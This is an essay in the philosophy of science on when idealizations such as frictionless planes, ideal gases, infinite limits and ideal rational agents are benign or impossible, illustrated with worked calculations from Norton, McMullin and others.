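# Benign and impossible idealizations in science, and which kind ideal rational agents are

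## What idealizations are and the ways a limit can be impossible

An idealization in science is a deliberate simplification or distortion that makes something complicated easier to calculate with or understand. A physics student works out how fast a block slides down a plane with no friction, though every real surface has some. A chemist relates the pressure of a gas to its volume by assuming that the gas is ideal, meaning that its particles move at random, take up no room and exert no forces on one another. Economists also idealize people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists omniscient, fully rational agents alongside frictionless planes among the well-known examples.

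None of these things exists, yet engineers use them to design working engines. Past success can't fully justify reasoning from idealizations, because some have failed. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, recall Einstein's static universe, a model in which the cosmos neither grows nor shrinks, and the mechanical aether, the substance physicists once thought light waves travelled through. They conclude that scientists have to check each idealization against something more realistic before relying on it. It is less obvious what the check should look for. Ladyman, in the survey *Idealization*, admits that nobody has a clear account of what separates a legitimate idealization from a plain falsehood.

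### Describing a thing inexactly, and describing another thing

In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of physics John Norton distinguished approximations from idealizations. An approximation is an inexact description of the target system, the real thing that a model is meant to describe, and it doesn't introduce another system. An idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target.

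Norton allows the other system to be a real object, a fiction, a piece of mathematics, or even a part of the target. Whether it is a good idealization depends on which of its properties someone wants to use. A clay brick is a good idealization of a wooden block for studying how blocks stack, but a useless one for studying how they float.

His first worked example is a body of unit mass that falls through a weakly resisting medium such as air. Gravity speeds the body up at the rate g, and the medium slows it in proportion to its speed v, with a friction coefficient k:

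dv/dt = g − kv

If the body starts from rest, its speed at time t is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − exp(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

When k is small and the fall has just begun, the later terms hardly matter, and the speed is close to gt. If g is 9.8 metres per second squared and k is 0.1 per second, the exact speed after one second is 9.33 metres per second, while gt gives 9.8, about 5% too much. After ten seconds the exact speed is 62 and gt gives 98. The gap continues to widen, since the exact speed levels off at g/k while gt keeps growing. So a small k makes gt accurate for a while, and the smaller k is, the longer it stays accurate.

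Used like this, "gt" is an approximation because it describes the speed of the body in the air slightly inaccurately. Now suppose someone imagines a second body of the same mass, falling under the same gravity in a vacuum. That body is an idealization, and gt describes its speed exactly. Norton calls this step from an approximation to an idealization promotion. The reverse, demotion, is to drop the vacuum and keep the formula. Demotion always works, but promotion sometimes fails, as his second example shows.

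Bacteria under good conditions double at regular intervals, so biologists describe the size of a colony by an exponential law, n(t) = n(0) exp(kt), where k is now a growth rate. The law is almost never exactly right, because a colony contains a whole number of bacteria and the formula nearly always gives a fraction. But an error of half a bacterium is 5% of a colony of ten and only one part in two million of a colony of a million, so the law becomes more accurate without limit as the colony grows. An infinite colony is still useless as an idealization, because the formula then becomes "infinity = infinity", which holds for every growth rate and so gives no information about any of them.

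This matters in genetics because geneticists often talk about infinite populations when they want to leave out random drift, the chance fluctuations in how common a gene variant is, which fade as populations grow. Abrams (2024), in *Infinite Population Models and Random Drift*, takes up Norton's argument and concludes that a literally infinite evolving population is incoherent. Natural selection changes the share of organisms that carry a variant, but in an infinite population that share would be infinity divided by infinity, which is undefined. Abrams reads "infinite population" as a figure of speech for leaving out some effect of drift, and considers the models themselves fine.

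Another way to promote the exponential law to an idealization is to imagine bacteria as a continuous, fluid-like stuff that can come in 10.4 units. The law is exactly true of that stuff. Ecologists do something similar when they model wolves and rabbits, and *The counterpossibles of science* mentions a suggestion by the philosophers Jenkins and Nolan that such models concern how a population is disposed to behave in impossible circumstances, where rabbits come in continuous amounts. So whether an approximation has a corresponding idealization depends partly on which system one chooses as the idealization.

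### Limit properties and limit systems

Both examples involve a sequence of systems. In one, the systems are falling bodies with k equal to 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001, and so on. Their speeds after one second are 9.33, 9.75 and 9.795 metres per second, and they approach 9.8 as k shrinks. The limit property is the value that a property approaches along the sequence. The limit system is the system that the sequence itself approaches, if there is one. Here it is the body in a vacuum, whose speed after one second is 9.8, so the limit system has the limit property and the promotion succeeds.

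In the bacteria example, the fractional error approaches a limit of zero, but there is no suitable limit system with that property. Norton also gives geometrical examples in which the limit system exists, but its value for the property differs from the value the sequence approaches.

The two are worth distinguishing because they carry different risks. We can work out a limit property from ordinary finite systems alone, by finding the value they approach. This doesn't require anything infinite or frictionless to exist, even in imagination. Someone who reasons from the limit system must also assume that its description makes sense and that the system has the property in question.

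### Four things "impossible" can mean

Ladyman asks why one impossible machine is acceptable "in ideal circumstances" and another is not. Nobody can build a perfectly reversible Carnot engine, a heat engine of the greatest possible efficiency, or a perpetual-motion machine that does nothing except turn heat entirely into work. Yet thermodynamics textbooks present the Carnot engine as a legitimate ideal and the perpetual-motion machine as fundamentally impossible. Ladyman thinks it doesn't help much to say that only the perpetual-motion machine breaks the laws of nature, because the laws themselves contain idealizations. Thermodynamics also freely uses frictionless pistons, and their absence from the world hardly looks accidental.

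It helps to separate four senses of the word.

In the mildest kind of impossibility, nobody ever achieves the limit in practice, as with a perfect vacuum. *Idealisation*, a chapter of online lecture notes that retells Norton's example with a skydiver, describes a NASA test chamber that still holds 2 grams of air after pumping, enough to ruffle a falling feather slightly. A better pump would leave less air, and no principle of mechanics rules out further improvement.

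In a stronger sense, a limit is impossible if physical law forbids it, but this depends on which theory's laws are meant. *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* (Gyenis 2025) sets out the usual view, on which a state of affairs is physically possible according to a theory if it is consistent with that theory's laws. This makes some strange things possible, such as a completely empty world according to most physical theories, and travel into one's own past according to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. An ideal can also be possible according to one theory and impossible according to another. Elementary mechanics treats friction as a number that can be zero, but a theory that includes the atoms of real surfaces, which attract and catch on each other, presumably rules out zero friction. The complete laws of the actual world cannot settle the matter, because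 nobody knows them. Gyenis points out that general relativity and the standard model of particle physics strictly contradict each other, so no world is consistent with both.

Uncomputability is a different sort of thing, a mathematical fact about programs. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Every program does one or the other on a given input, so the complete list of right answers exists as a mathematical object, but no program can always finish with the right answer. People still reason about what would follow if such a program existed, and they accept some conclusions and reject others. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, gives two examples that both suppose a program could decide which formulas of logic are valid. It is true that a program could then also decide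 the halting problem, but false that a program could then also decide every truth of arithmetic. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow if something impossible were true a counterpossible. The orthodox theory counts all counterpossibles as true, which would make both of Jenny's examples true.

Whether a physical device could do what no program can is then a question for physics. Kreinovich (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, observes that physicists have found no process that does this but can imagine one. With unlimited time and a perfectly working time machine, one could run a program and have the machine send a message back in time if the program ever stopped.

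In the strongest sense, a limit is impossible because its description contradicts itself. The reversible processes that a Carnot engine requires may be an example. In these processes, temperatures and pressures balance so finely that the process could run equally well in either direction. Norton (2016), in *The impossible process*, argues that the usual descriptions of them are contradictory, because if the forces balance, the system is in equilibrium and nothing happens. Making the process "infinitely slow" doesn't remove the contradiction, since a process that is infinitely slow at every stage never gets past any stage. Changing the laws of physics wouldn't remove it either.

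If Norton is right about this, the ideal Ladyman treats as respectable is self-contradictory, which is the worst kind of impossibility. Yet thermodynamics has drawn correct conclusions from it since Sadi Carnot's work of 1824. Norton argues that the useful results are limit properties of real, slightly unbalanced processes, so nobody needed the contradictory process. Whether or not he is right about that, the severity of an impossibility seems to be a poor guide to how much harm it does.

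### The ideal gas is impossible too

The ideal gas is so familiar that people tend to overlook its impossibility. Strevens's *The Structure of Asymptotic Idealization* describes its molecules as infinitely small and never colliding, with no long-range forces between them. Real molecules consist of nuclei and electrons, take up space, and attract and repel their neighbours. No one could make a gas of sizeless particles that don't interact, however skilled they were, because the physics of atoms rules it out.

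Even so, thin gases come close to obeying Boyle's law, which holds exactly for the ideal gas and makes pressure inversely proportional to volume. Thinning a gas doesn't change the size of its molecules, but it reduces the fraction of the space they fill and the share of their time they spend near one another, and the error in the pressure shrinks as a result. Real gases therefore approach the ideal gas in their pressure but not in the size of their molecules.

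The same fiction fails for other purposes. Norton considers colliding spheres shrunk to points. Working out how two particles move after a collision requires six numbers, three components of velocity for each. Conservation of momentum supplies three equations and conservation of energy a fourth. For spheres, the angle at which their surfaces touch supplies the rest. Points have no surfaces, so the outcome is undetermined. Treating molecules as sizeless is therefore safe for calculating the pressure of a thin gas, but not for calculating how collisions change the molecules' speeds.

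Whether an idealized system could exist and whether real systems approach it in the respect that matters are therefore separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. Norton's brick exists, but it doesn't help with floating. Einstein's static universe satisfied the equations of his own theory, but the real universe expands. The ideal gas can't exist, yet it works as an idealization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a condition from the philosopher Ronald Laymon that makes the second question fairly exact: as a system's properties get closer to the ideal, its behaviour must get closer to the ideal's behaviour.

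An idealization is benign if real systems approach its relevant property as the known distortions shrink. An idealization is impossible if its limit system cannot exist, in some stated sense of "cannot". An idealization can be both, as the ideal gas is for the pressure of a thin gas.

### Two ideal agents

Theorists of intelligence and choice also have ideals. One is AIXI, an agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It learns about its surroundings by considering every program that could have produced its observations so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI because its predictions are uncomputable.

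An expected-utility maximizer always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value, using one consistent set of probabilities and values. Economists often assume that people's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, conditions that make a person choose this way. *Idealisation* notes that the axioms are supposed to characterise how a rational person should behave, and that people often fall short of them.

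That "should" has no counterpart in the case of the plane or the gas. People hold up ideal agents as something to become more like, but nobody thinks that a rough surface ought to be smoother. An ideal can be worth aiming at even if real agents aren't getting any nearer to it. The kind of impossibility is also harder to identify than it was for AIXI. A program that picks the better of two simple bets by fixed odds and payoffs is easy to write, and within that tiny world it is a perfect expected-utility maximizer. An agent that did the same for every choice it could ever face, with consistent probabilities for all the truths of logic and arithmetic, would be much harder to write.

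## The view that an idealization is sound when it can be removed step by step

One natural rule for idealizing is that scientists may leave something out as long as they could put it back. The philosopher Ernan McMullin gave this rule its best-known form in *Galilean Idealization* (1985). The title refers to Galileo, who worked out how bodies fall and swing by first ignoring air and friction. McMullin described two kinds of idealization, which Bakshi (2022) quotes him on in *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*. In construct idealization, a scientist simplifies the model, for instance by treating a planet as a perfect sphere. In causal idealization, the scientist simplifies the situation itself, in a laboratory or in thought, to study one cause at a time. According to McMullin, Galileo saw that we can understand several causes acting together only by first studying them separately and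 then combining them.

De-idealization is the philosophical term for putting back what a model left out. A textbook pendulum swings forever, for example, and a physicist can make it more realistic by adding terms for air resistance and friction. In a passage quoted by Saatsi (2015), in *Models, Idealisations, and Realism*, McMullin argues that if a model merely happened to fit the data, there would be no reason for its predictions to improve when someone undid a simplification. They improve fairly regularly, so the model probably had the structure of the real thing roughly right from the start. Some philosophers also hold that a model explains only if putting back what it left out would make it more accurate. Jebeile and Kennedy (2015), in *Explaining with Models*, call this the de-idealization thesis.

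In 2004, the philosopher of physics John Earman used a similar idea to test single effects. He argued that if an effect disappears when we remove the idealizations, we shouldn't count it as a genuine physical effect. This test is less demanding than McMullin's requirement, since the rest of the model can be as unrealistic as you like provided that the effect survives.

### A block on a slope

The frictionless plane is the view's best case. When a block slides down a slope of angle θ, gravity accelerates it along the slope by g sin θ. Gravity also presses it against the surface, and friction resists the sliding in proportion to that pressure, with a coefficient μ. The acceleration is

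a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

If g is 9.81 metres per second squared and the angle θ is 30 degrees, the block accelerates at 4.06 metres per second squared when μ is 0.1, at 4.82 when μ is 0.01, and at 4.91 when there is no friction. The frictionless figure is too high by μg cos θ, which here is 8.5 times μ, so cutting μ tenfold cuts the error tenfold. The frictionless model becomes useless when μ is above about 0.58, because friction can then hold the block still, while the model has it accelerating down the slope.

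Nguyen and Frigg (2020), in *Unlocking Limits*, do the same calculation for a ski-jumper and use it to guarantee the frictionless model's accuracy. They choose the largest error in the skier's position they will accept, then work out how small the coefficient of friction μ has to be. After t seconds, the model puts the skier too far down the slope by ½μgt² cos θ. On a 30-degree slope, it is accurate to within 10 centimetres after two seconds if μ is below about 0.006. For the same accuracy after ten seconds, μ must be below about 0.0002.

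This works even when the friction isn't negligible. If μ is 0.1, the model is still informative, but the margin after two seconds is 1.7 metres. Nguyen and Frigg disagree here with Strevens, who holds that when we idealize a factor away, we are saying that it makes no difference to what we want to explain. On their account, the factor can make a large difference, as long as we know how large.

The guarantee holds only if the ideal has the value that the real systems approach. Nguyen and Frigg give an example where it doesn't. Someone wants to carpet a staircase that rises one metre over a horizontal distance of one metre. It has so many steps that they treat it as a smooth ramp, which would be √2, or about 1.41, metres long. Adding more steps makes the staircase look more like the ramp, but the risers always add up to one metre and the treads to another, so the carpet has to be 2 metres long.

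Nobody can write down the full formula for a real skier. The snow is uneven, the air resistance depends on the skier's posture, and there may be forces no one has thought of. Nguyen and Frigg conclude that scientists have to assume, without proof, that the true path would approach the model's path if all the omitted factors shrank together. This assumption has worked very well in mechanics, but not everywhere. Henri Poincaré found that when three bodies attract one another, two almost identical starting positions can lead to very different paths. For such systems, the assumption is safe only over limited periods.

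### Two ways to lose friction

There is a further complication that the block hides. Suppose that a solid ball of mass m and radius R rolls down the same slope without slipping. It needs friction to do this, because the grip of the surface is what makes it turn. If the grip exerts a force F up the slope, the motion along the slope obeys

ma = mg sin θ − F

The same force spins the ball. A solid ball resists spinning by an amount (2/5)mR², which makes F equal to (2/5)ma. Putting this into the first equation gives

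a = (5/7)g sin θ

or 3.50 metres per second squared at 30 degrees. The ball is slower than the frictionless block because two sevenths of its energy of motion goes into spin. None of it is lost to rubbing, since the point that touches the slope is momentarily at rest.

Real balls are a little slower still, because the ball and the surface deform slightly where they meet. This effect, called rolling resistance, is smaller for harder materials. As rolling resistance approaches zero, the ball's acceleration approaches 3.50.

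If the slope is made more slippery instead, then at 30 degrees the ball begins to slip once μ falls below about 0.165 (assuming for simplicity that one coefficient covers both gripping and slipping). The block's formula then applies to the ball, and its acceleration rises from 3.50 towards 4.91 as μ goes to zero.

So "no friction" can mean either of two limits for the same ball on the same slope, depending on what we remove. Neither limit is more correct. In both, the distance covered grows with the square of the time, so Galileo could study how bodies fall by rolling balls down a grooved board. But anyone who timed a rolling ball and calculated g from the formula for a frictionless block would get a value almost 30% too low.

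### What the ideal gas is good for

Luo and Chua use the ideal gas as their standard example of an idealization that physicists know how to remove. For n moles of gas with pressure P, volume V and temperature T, the ideal law is PV = nRT, where R is a constant. The van der Waals equation puts back two of the things that the law omits:

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

Here a measures how strongly the molecules attract one another and b measures how much room they take up. If we solve for the pressure and expand the result in powers of the density n/V, we get

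PV/nRT = 1 + (b − a/RT)(n/V) + …

The leading term, 1, describes the ideal gas. The next term, the first virial correction, is proportional to the density. If a gas's pressure differs from the ideal value by 1%, the difference falls to about 0.1% when the gas expands to ten times its volume at the same temperature.

The size of the molecules raises the pressure and their attraction lowers it, so the two distortions in the bracket partly cancel. At the temperature a/Rb they cancel exactly in this term. At that temperature the ideal law can be very accurate although neither distortion is small, and correcting for the size of the molecules alone would make the prediction worse. So even in the textbook case, removing idealizations one at a time may not improve a model at every step.

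Boyle's law and the equations above also assume that the gas is in equilibrium, with its energy spread evenly. Molecules reach that state by exchanging energy when they collide. Ideal particles never interact, so they can't bring one another to equilibrium. If we mix fast and slow ones in a box with perfectly reflecting walls, each will keep its speed forever. A real gas eventually reaches equilibrium however thin it is, though a thinner gas takes longer because its molecules collide less often. Michael Weisberg, another philosopher of science, has written that low-pressure gases behave as if there were no collisions. He was discussing the pressure of a gas already in equilibrium, and his claim is true of that, but not of how the gas reaches equilibrium.

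An ideal is therefore benign only with respect to particular properties. Earman's principle gives the right result for the gas. The failure to settle disappears when we restore even the slightest interaction, so we shouldn't expect it in real gases.

The principle is harder to apply when experimenters observe an effect that theorists can derive only from the idealized system. *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems* (Landsman 2013) examines an apparent case. The laws governing a magnet may favour no direction, yet a real magnet ends up pointing in one. According to the usual arguments in quantum theory, only an infinitely large system can do this, but real magnets are finite.

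Landsman borrows an example from the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, in which a graph stays at −1, climbs in a straight line to +1 and stays there. However steep we make the climb, the graph remains unbroken, and it jumps only in the limit. We get no warning of the jump if we only check whether the graph is broken, but we can see it coming if we track how steep the climb is. Butterfield thinks that in such cases the weaker behaviour before the limit is the physically real one. Landsman argues that this holds for magnets too, because a large finite system becomes so sensitive to asymmetry that a tiny disturbance is enough to pick a direction. If so, the effect survives when the idealization is removed and Earman's principle stands, although Robert Batterman and others think that some explanations in physics need the infinite limit.

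### Ideally rational believers

In a 1986 passage that Saatsi quotes, the philosopher David Lewis lists ideal thinkers with the standard examples from physics: "the frictionless planes, the ideal gases, the ideally rational belief systems". He held that all of them exist in other possible worlds and are useful because we can compare actual things with them. An idealized theory is false of our world but true of worlds that we take to be close to it.

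This groups the three by what they are but doesn't show whether they pass the same test. For the plane, we have a number, μ, and a formula for the error. To do the same for a system of beliefs, someone would have to say which faults separate it from the ideal, how to measure them, and whether the conclusions we care about converge as the faults shrink. The rolling ball example suggests the order in which we remove the faults might also matter.

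Milton Friedman made a similar comparison in a 1953 essay, arguing that if physicists may assume a vacuum when they study falling bodies, economists may assume that firms maximize their profits. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, thinks this analogy matches the wrong things. Assuming a vacuum removes air resistance so that only gravity acts on the falling body. The equivalent assumption in economics is that motives other than profit have no strength. The profit motive corresponds to gravity, and assuming a vacuum does not establish that gravity exists.

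The same question arises for ideally rational belief. If human errors are disturbances to a basically rational process, removing them leaves that process, much as pumping out the air leaves gravity. If the errors come from the way the process works, it isn't clear what removing them would leave.

Frank Knight's version of "economic man" shows how awkward it can be to put back what an idealization removes. In 1921 Knight gave this imaginary person perfect knowledge and foresight. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, point out that the obvious correction, giving him back some ignorance, wasn't simple on Knight's own account, because Knight divided ignorance into risk, which we can describe with probabilities, and genuine uncertainty, which we can't. He later remarked that his perfectly informed man was a slot machine, with no intelligence or reasoning power. A more realistic version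 would have to be able to think, which Knuuttila and Morgan observe is a considerable problem in artificial intelligence, whereas correcting the model of the block took only one added term.

### Why the steps may not reverse

Knuuttila and Morgan's larger complaint is that philosophers treat de-idealization as idealization in reverse, which assumes that scientists began with a detailed picture and removed parts of it. Scientists often began with something simple, such as crossing supply and demand curves, so they had no fuller version to return to.

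Where there are omitted factors to restore, they may depend on one another, or they may be too small to matter alone but matter together. Modellers also choose some assumptions to make the equations solvable, and the model can become unusable without them. And much of the work is inventing something new, with no earlier simplification to reverse. For example, economists' notion of utility, the value that a person gets from something, becomes usable in medicine as the quality-adjusted life year, which scores a year in full health as 1 and death as 0. To make this measure, researchers had to decide what utility means for a patient, choose a scale, and survey people with a particular illness.

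In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, Rice (2018) argues that in many models the false parts can't be separated from the true ones. One of his examples models a fluid as points that hop around a grid of hexagons. Each point can move in only six directions, and when points meet so that their momenta cancel, they turn by 60 degrees. Real fluids don't have a grid or follow this rule. Yet when a computer applies these steps to many points many times, it reproduces much of the large-scale behaviour of real fluids. It is hard to see which assumption one would correct first. Rice calls such models holistic distortions and thinks they need a different kind of justification.

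Angela Potochnik goes further in a 2017 book, arguing that idealizations are "rampant and unchecked" and should be. She thinks some are permanent because scientists aren't trying to remove them. She also finds that scientists make little effort to control the influence of idealizations.

Together, these objections seriously weaken the idea that every good model comes with a way to remove its idealizations step by step, but they weaken Earman's test less. Someone who uses the hexagonal grid to study how a fluid flows past an obstacle can still ask whether the flow pattern depends on the grid, even if the grid cannot be removed gradually. Saatsi suggests roughly this kind of standard, on which a model's success is explained if its false assumptions could have been different without spoiling its predictions.

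### Checking without a complete description

In their February 2026 paper, Luo and Chua reply to these critics. They agree that nobody can compare a model with a complete description of the world, because nobody has one. But they deny that McMullin asked for this, since he wrote of adding complexities back gradually. They argue that an idealized model is justified by being close, in the respects that matter for its purpose, to something more realistic, which may itself be idealized. They describe three ways of showing this closeness, each weaker than a return to the full truth.

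The strictest kind is intra-model de-idealization, which works within a family of models that differ only in the value of some quantity, like the block's μ or the gas's a and b. It isn't always possible. Cosmologists can describe an expanding, curved spacetime with a number called the cosmological constant, and shrinking that number to zero gives flat spacetime. But the energy doesn't approach its flat-spacetime value smoothly, so the check fails for energy.

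Inter-model de-idealization compares models of different families. The first models of black holes in general relativity were perfectly symmetrical, and they contained singularities, where the curvature of spacetime becomes infinite. For a long time physicists suspected that the symmetry caused the singularities, but they had no practical way of relaxing it step by step. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking instead proved that singularities follow from much more general conditions, which don't include symmetry. In their theorems, a singularity is a path through spacetime that comes to an end, which doesn't always coincide with infinite curvature, but Luo and Chua accept the two notions as continuous enough. They also allow comparisons across subjects, for example when physicists argue that gravitational waves carry energy because they resemble electromagnetic waves in the relevant ways.

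In measurement de-idealization, scientists compare a series of improved models with a series of measurements to see whether the gap closes. Early calculations from Newton's law of gravity had the Moon's orbit turning only about half as fast as astronomers observed, and some astronomers began to doubt the law. Alexis Clairaut then carried the calculation one step further and accounted for the missing half.

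How closely a model must match experiment depends on the purpose, and sometimes the standard looks generous. In the 1960s physicists compared models of a gas at its critical point, where the difference between gas and liquid disappears, using a number that describes how pressure varies with volume there. Experiments suggested about 4.2. The older models gave 3, and the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that physicists also apply to fluids, gave about 5.2. Luo and Chua count this in the Ising model's favour, though its value was barely closer than that of the older models. The better evidence is that the gap kept narrowing as both the model and the experiments improved. Luo and Chua concede that readers with stricter standards may prefer not to call this kind of check de-idealization at all.

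Their most instructive example is the Bohr model, partly because McMullin had used it himself. In 1913 Niels Bohr described the hydrogen atom as an electron orbiting a nucleus that never moves. He ignored relativity, and he assumed that the electron didn't radiate, although the physics of the time required it to. The model correctly predicted, to three figures, the Rydberg constant, which fixes the colours of light that hydrogen emits. In 1916 Arnold Sommerfeld removed one of the idealizations by adding relativity, and the improved model accounted for the fine splitting of hydrogen's spectral lines. McMullin took this kind of success as a sign that a model has the structure of its object roughly right.

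Other discrepancies remained, and further corrections didn't remove them. Physicists were giving up on the model before Erwin Schrödinger's quantum mechanics replaced it in 1926. In Schrödinger's theory the electron has no orbit, so Sommerfeld had improved the predictions by correcting the electron's speed along a path that doesn't exist.

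## The view that impossible limits should be treated only as approximations

Scientists reach many ideals by taking a limit, letting some quantity grow or shrink without end. In such cases, Norton advises keeping the value that the property approaches and being ready to drop the ideal system altogether. He doesn't reject a system just because it is impossible. In *Infinite Idealizations*, Norton (2012) accepts the ideal gas, which we can describe without contradiction. The gas law follows for any large number of separate things that exert no forces on one another, so it also gives the osmotic pressure of molecules in a dilute solution in water.

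His complaint is about assuming that a limit will always supply a system as well behaved as this one.

### Three shapes that grow

Norton makes the point with geometry. Cut a ball of radius 1 in half and put a cylinder of length a between the halves. The result is a capsule, and the ratio of its surface area to its volume is

(2πa + 4π)/(πa + 4π/3)

As a grows, the two terms that don't contain a matter less and less, and the ratio approaches 2. The capsule itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is also 2. (An infinite cylinder has infinite area and infinite volume, so Norton has to define its ratio as the one that longer and longer pieces of it approach.)

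Now suppose a sphere grows equally in all directions. At radius r its area is 4πr² and its volume is 4πr³/3, so the ratio of area to volume is 3/r, which approaches zero. But no infinite sphere exists to have a ratio of zero, because a sphere consists of the points at some fixed distance from a centre, and no point in ordinary space is infinitely far from another. The limit of zero describes only the finite spheres, whose ratios get as small as you like without reaching it. Norton thinks that if anything deserves to be the end of the sequence, it is a flat plane, which has no centre, although every sphere in the sequence has one.

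The last shape is a ball of radius 1 stretched in one direction until its tips are at distance a from the centre. As a grows, the surface of this ellipsoid at any fixed distance from the middle approaches that of a cylinder. When a is 1,000, for example, the radius ten units from the middle is 0.99995. So the limit system is again the infinite cylinder, with its ratio of 2. But the ellipsoid's volume is 4πa/3 and its area approaches π²a in proportion, so its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36.

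| Size (a or r) | Capsule | Sphere | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.571 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 2.118 | 0.3 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.013 | 0.03 | 2.356 |
| 1,000 | 2.001 | 0.003 | 2.356 |
| Value approached | 2 | 0 | 2.356 |
| Value for the limit system | 2 | no such system | 2 |

The difference between the capsule and the ellipsoid comes from their ends. The capsule's caps stay the same size while the middle grows, so their share of the whole vanishes. The ellipsoid's taper stretches with the rest of the body, and halfway from the centre to a tip the radius is always 0.87. Along the ellipsoid's length, the radius averages π/4 and its square averages 2/3. For a very long thin body, the ratio of surface area to volume is twice the first average divided by the second, which gives 3π/4. The infinite cylinder has no taper, because the radius at any fixed distance from the centre approaches 1 as the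 ellipsoid lengthens.

Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio of a long ellipsoid gives a value 15% too low, and making the ellipsoid longer doesn't remove the error. There is the same kind of mismatch between the carpeted staircase and the smooth ramp.

### Matter in ever smaller pieces

Statistical physics explains heat and pressure by the average behaviour of enormous numbers of molecules, and physicists routinely let that number go to infinity. Norton finds all three patterns there.

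In the continuum limit, which the physicist A. Compagner described in 1989, pieces of matter become smaller and more numerous while their total volume stays the same. If their diameter is halved, there must be eight times as many. One would expect the result to be a smooth substance. If the pieces fill half of a box, for example, the substance should fill the whole box at half their density.

Norton shows why this doesn't happen by comparing it to halftone printing, which imitates grey with black dots on white paper. If a unit square is divided into a chequerboard with squares of side 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, half of the area is black at every stage, but no point ever turns grey. The point a third of the way across and a third of the way up is white every time. The point a third of the way across and two fifths of the way up repeats the pattern white, white, black, black forever,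 so it never settles on a colour.

Uniform grey does seem to be the limit in a weaker sense, because the share of black in any patch you mark out approaches a half. That is probably all that most people who model a fluid as continuous need. But the grey square is then accurate for patches but not for individual points, and we know this only from looking at the finite chequerboards.

Physicists use another limit, the Boltzmann-Grad limit, to derive Boltzmann's equation, which describes how collisions change the positions and speeds of the molecules in a thin gas. They treat the molecules as n hard spheres of diameter d, and let n grow and d shrink so that nd² stays fixed. A sphere with a tenth of the diameter has a hundredth of the cross-sectional area, so if there are a hundred times as many spheres, each still travels about as far between collisions. Meanwhile the share of space they fill,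 which is proportional to nd³, falls to a tenth.

At the limit the spheres are points, which have no surfaces to determine how they bounce when they collide. Sizeless molecules raised the same problem earlier. The points also almost never collide, even though the equation is about collisions and every gas in the sequence has a steady rate of them. The derivation works because it uses the size and shape of the spheres at every stage before the limit.

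### A chain that starts moving by itself

The most common limit in the subject is the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of molecules and the volume grow together while the density stays constant. Some textbook authors only track how quantities such as the energy per molecule approach fixed values as the system grows. Others, such as the mathematical physicist David Ruelle, study a system with infinitely many parts. Norton gives a simple example of what can go wrong with the infinite system.

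Take a row of masses, each of mass 1, with springs of stiffness 1 between neighbours. It is a crude model of a crystal. If x_n is the distance of mass number n from its resting place, Newton's law for it is

x_n″ = (x_{n+1} − x_n) − (x_n − x_{n−1})

where the two dashes stand for acceleration. If a finite row starts at rest with its springs relaxed, it stays at rest. An infinite row can stay at rest too, but its equations also allow something else. Suppose that from time zero onwards masses 1 and 2 both move according to

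f(t) = (1/t) exp(−1/t)

This function starts very gently. At time zero its speed, acceleration and all higher rates of change are zero. At time 0.05 it has reached only 0.00000004, but by time 1 it has reached 0.37.

Mass 2 can move like this only if mass 3 pulls on it in the right way, and Newton's law for mass 2 tells us how mass 3 has to move:

x_3 = f″ + f

The law for mass 3 then gives the motion of mass 4,

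x_4 = f″″ + 3f″ + f

and we can continue like this forever, in both directions. All these motions are zero at time zero. So the whole row starts at rest and then begins to move, with every mass obeying Newton's law at every moment. The energy comes from nowhere. Nothing determines when the motion begins, either, since the row could just as well wait a year first.

This construction needs each mass to have a next neighbour to pull it, so it works in the infinite row but fails at the end of a row of a million masses. The physicist Oscar Lanford had described a similar case in 1975, in which infinitely many hard spheres lie still until a disturbance arrives "from infinity". As with the ellipsoid, the limit system exists but lacks a property that every finite system has.

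### Heat that flows between equal temperatures

Thermodynamically reversible processes, the ones that a perfect Carnot engine would need, fail in a way that is easier to calculate. When an amount of heat Q passes from a hot body to a cold one, it creates entropy, which measures how much ability to do work has been lost:

ΔS = Q/T_cold − Q/T_hot

The closer the two temperatures are, the less waste there is, but the more slowly the heat flows. In an example from Norton, the heat that passes equals 100 times the temperature difference, multiplied by the time taken. If the hot body is at 10 degrees above absolute zero and the cold one at 9, then 100 units of heat pass in one unit of time and create 1.11 units of entropy. If the cold body is at 9.9 degrees, the same heat takes ten times as long to pass and creates 0.101 units. At 9.999 degrees, it takes a thousand times as long as in the first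 case and creates 0.001 units.

The limiting values are 100 units of heat, no temperature difference and no new entropy. Together they describe textbook reversible heat transfer. No process could have all three, because two bodies at the same temperature pass no heat, however long they stay in contact.

In his 2016 paper, Norton proposes using "reversible process" as the name for a set of real, slightly wasteful processes. Some run forwards and some backwards, and in each direction the driving forces can be as small as you like. After drafting this, he found that the physicist Pierre Duhem had published essentially the same account in 1903.

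He then has to show that thermodynamics needs only the real processes, and he rederives several of its main results, beginning with Carnot's limit on engines. The efficiency of an engine is the share of the heat drawn from its hot side that it turns into work. To use made-up numbers, suppose the efficiency of real engines approaches 40% as they run more and more gently. Such an engine run backwards is a heat pump, and gentle enough pumps come close to delivering 100 units of heat to the hot side for 40 units of work, so we can choose one that needs 41.

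Suppose someone claims to have an engine with an efficiency of 50%. From 82 units of heat it would produce 41 units of work, exactly enough to run the pump. The pump puts 100 units of heat into the hot side and the engine takes 82 out, so 18 units have moved from cold to hot with no outside help, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The same argument, which never uses a perfect engine, would refute a claim of only 40.1% if the pump were gentler and needed 40.05 units of work.

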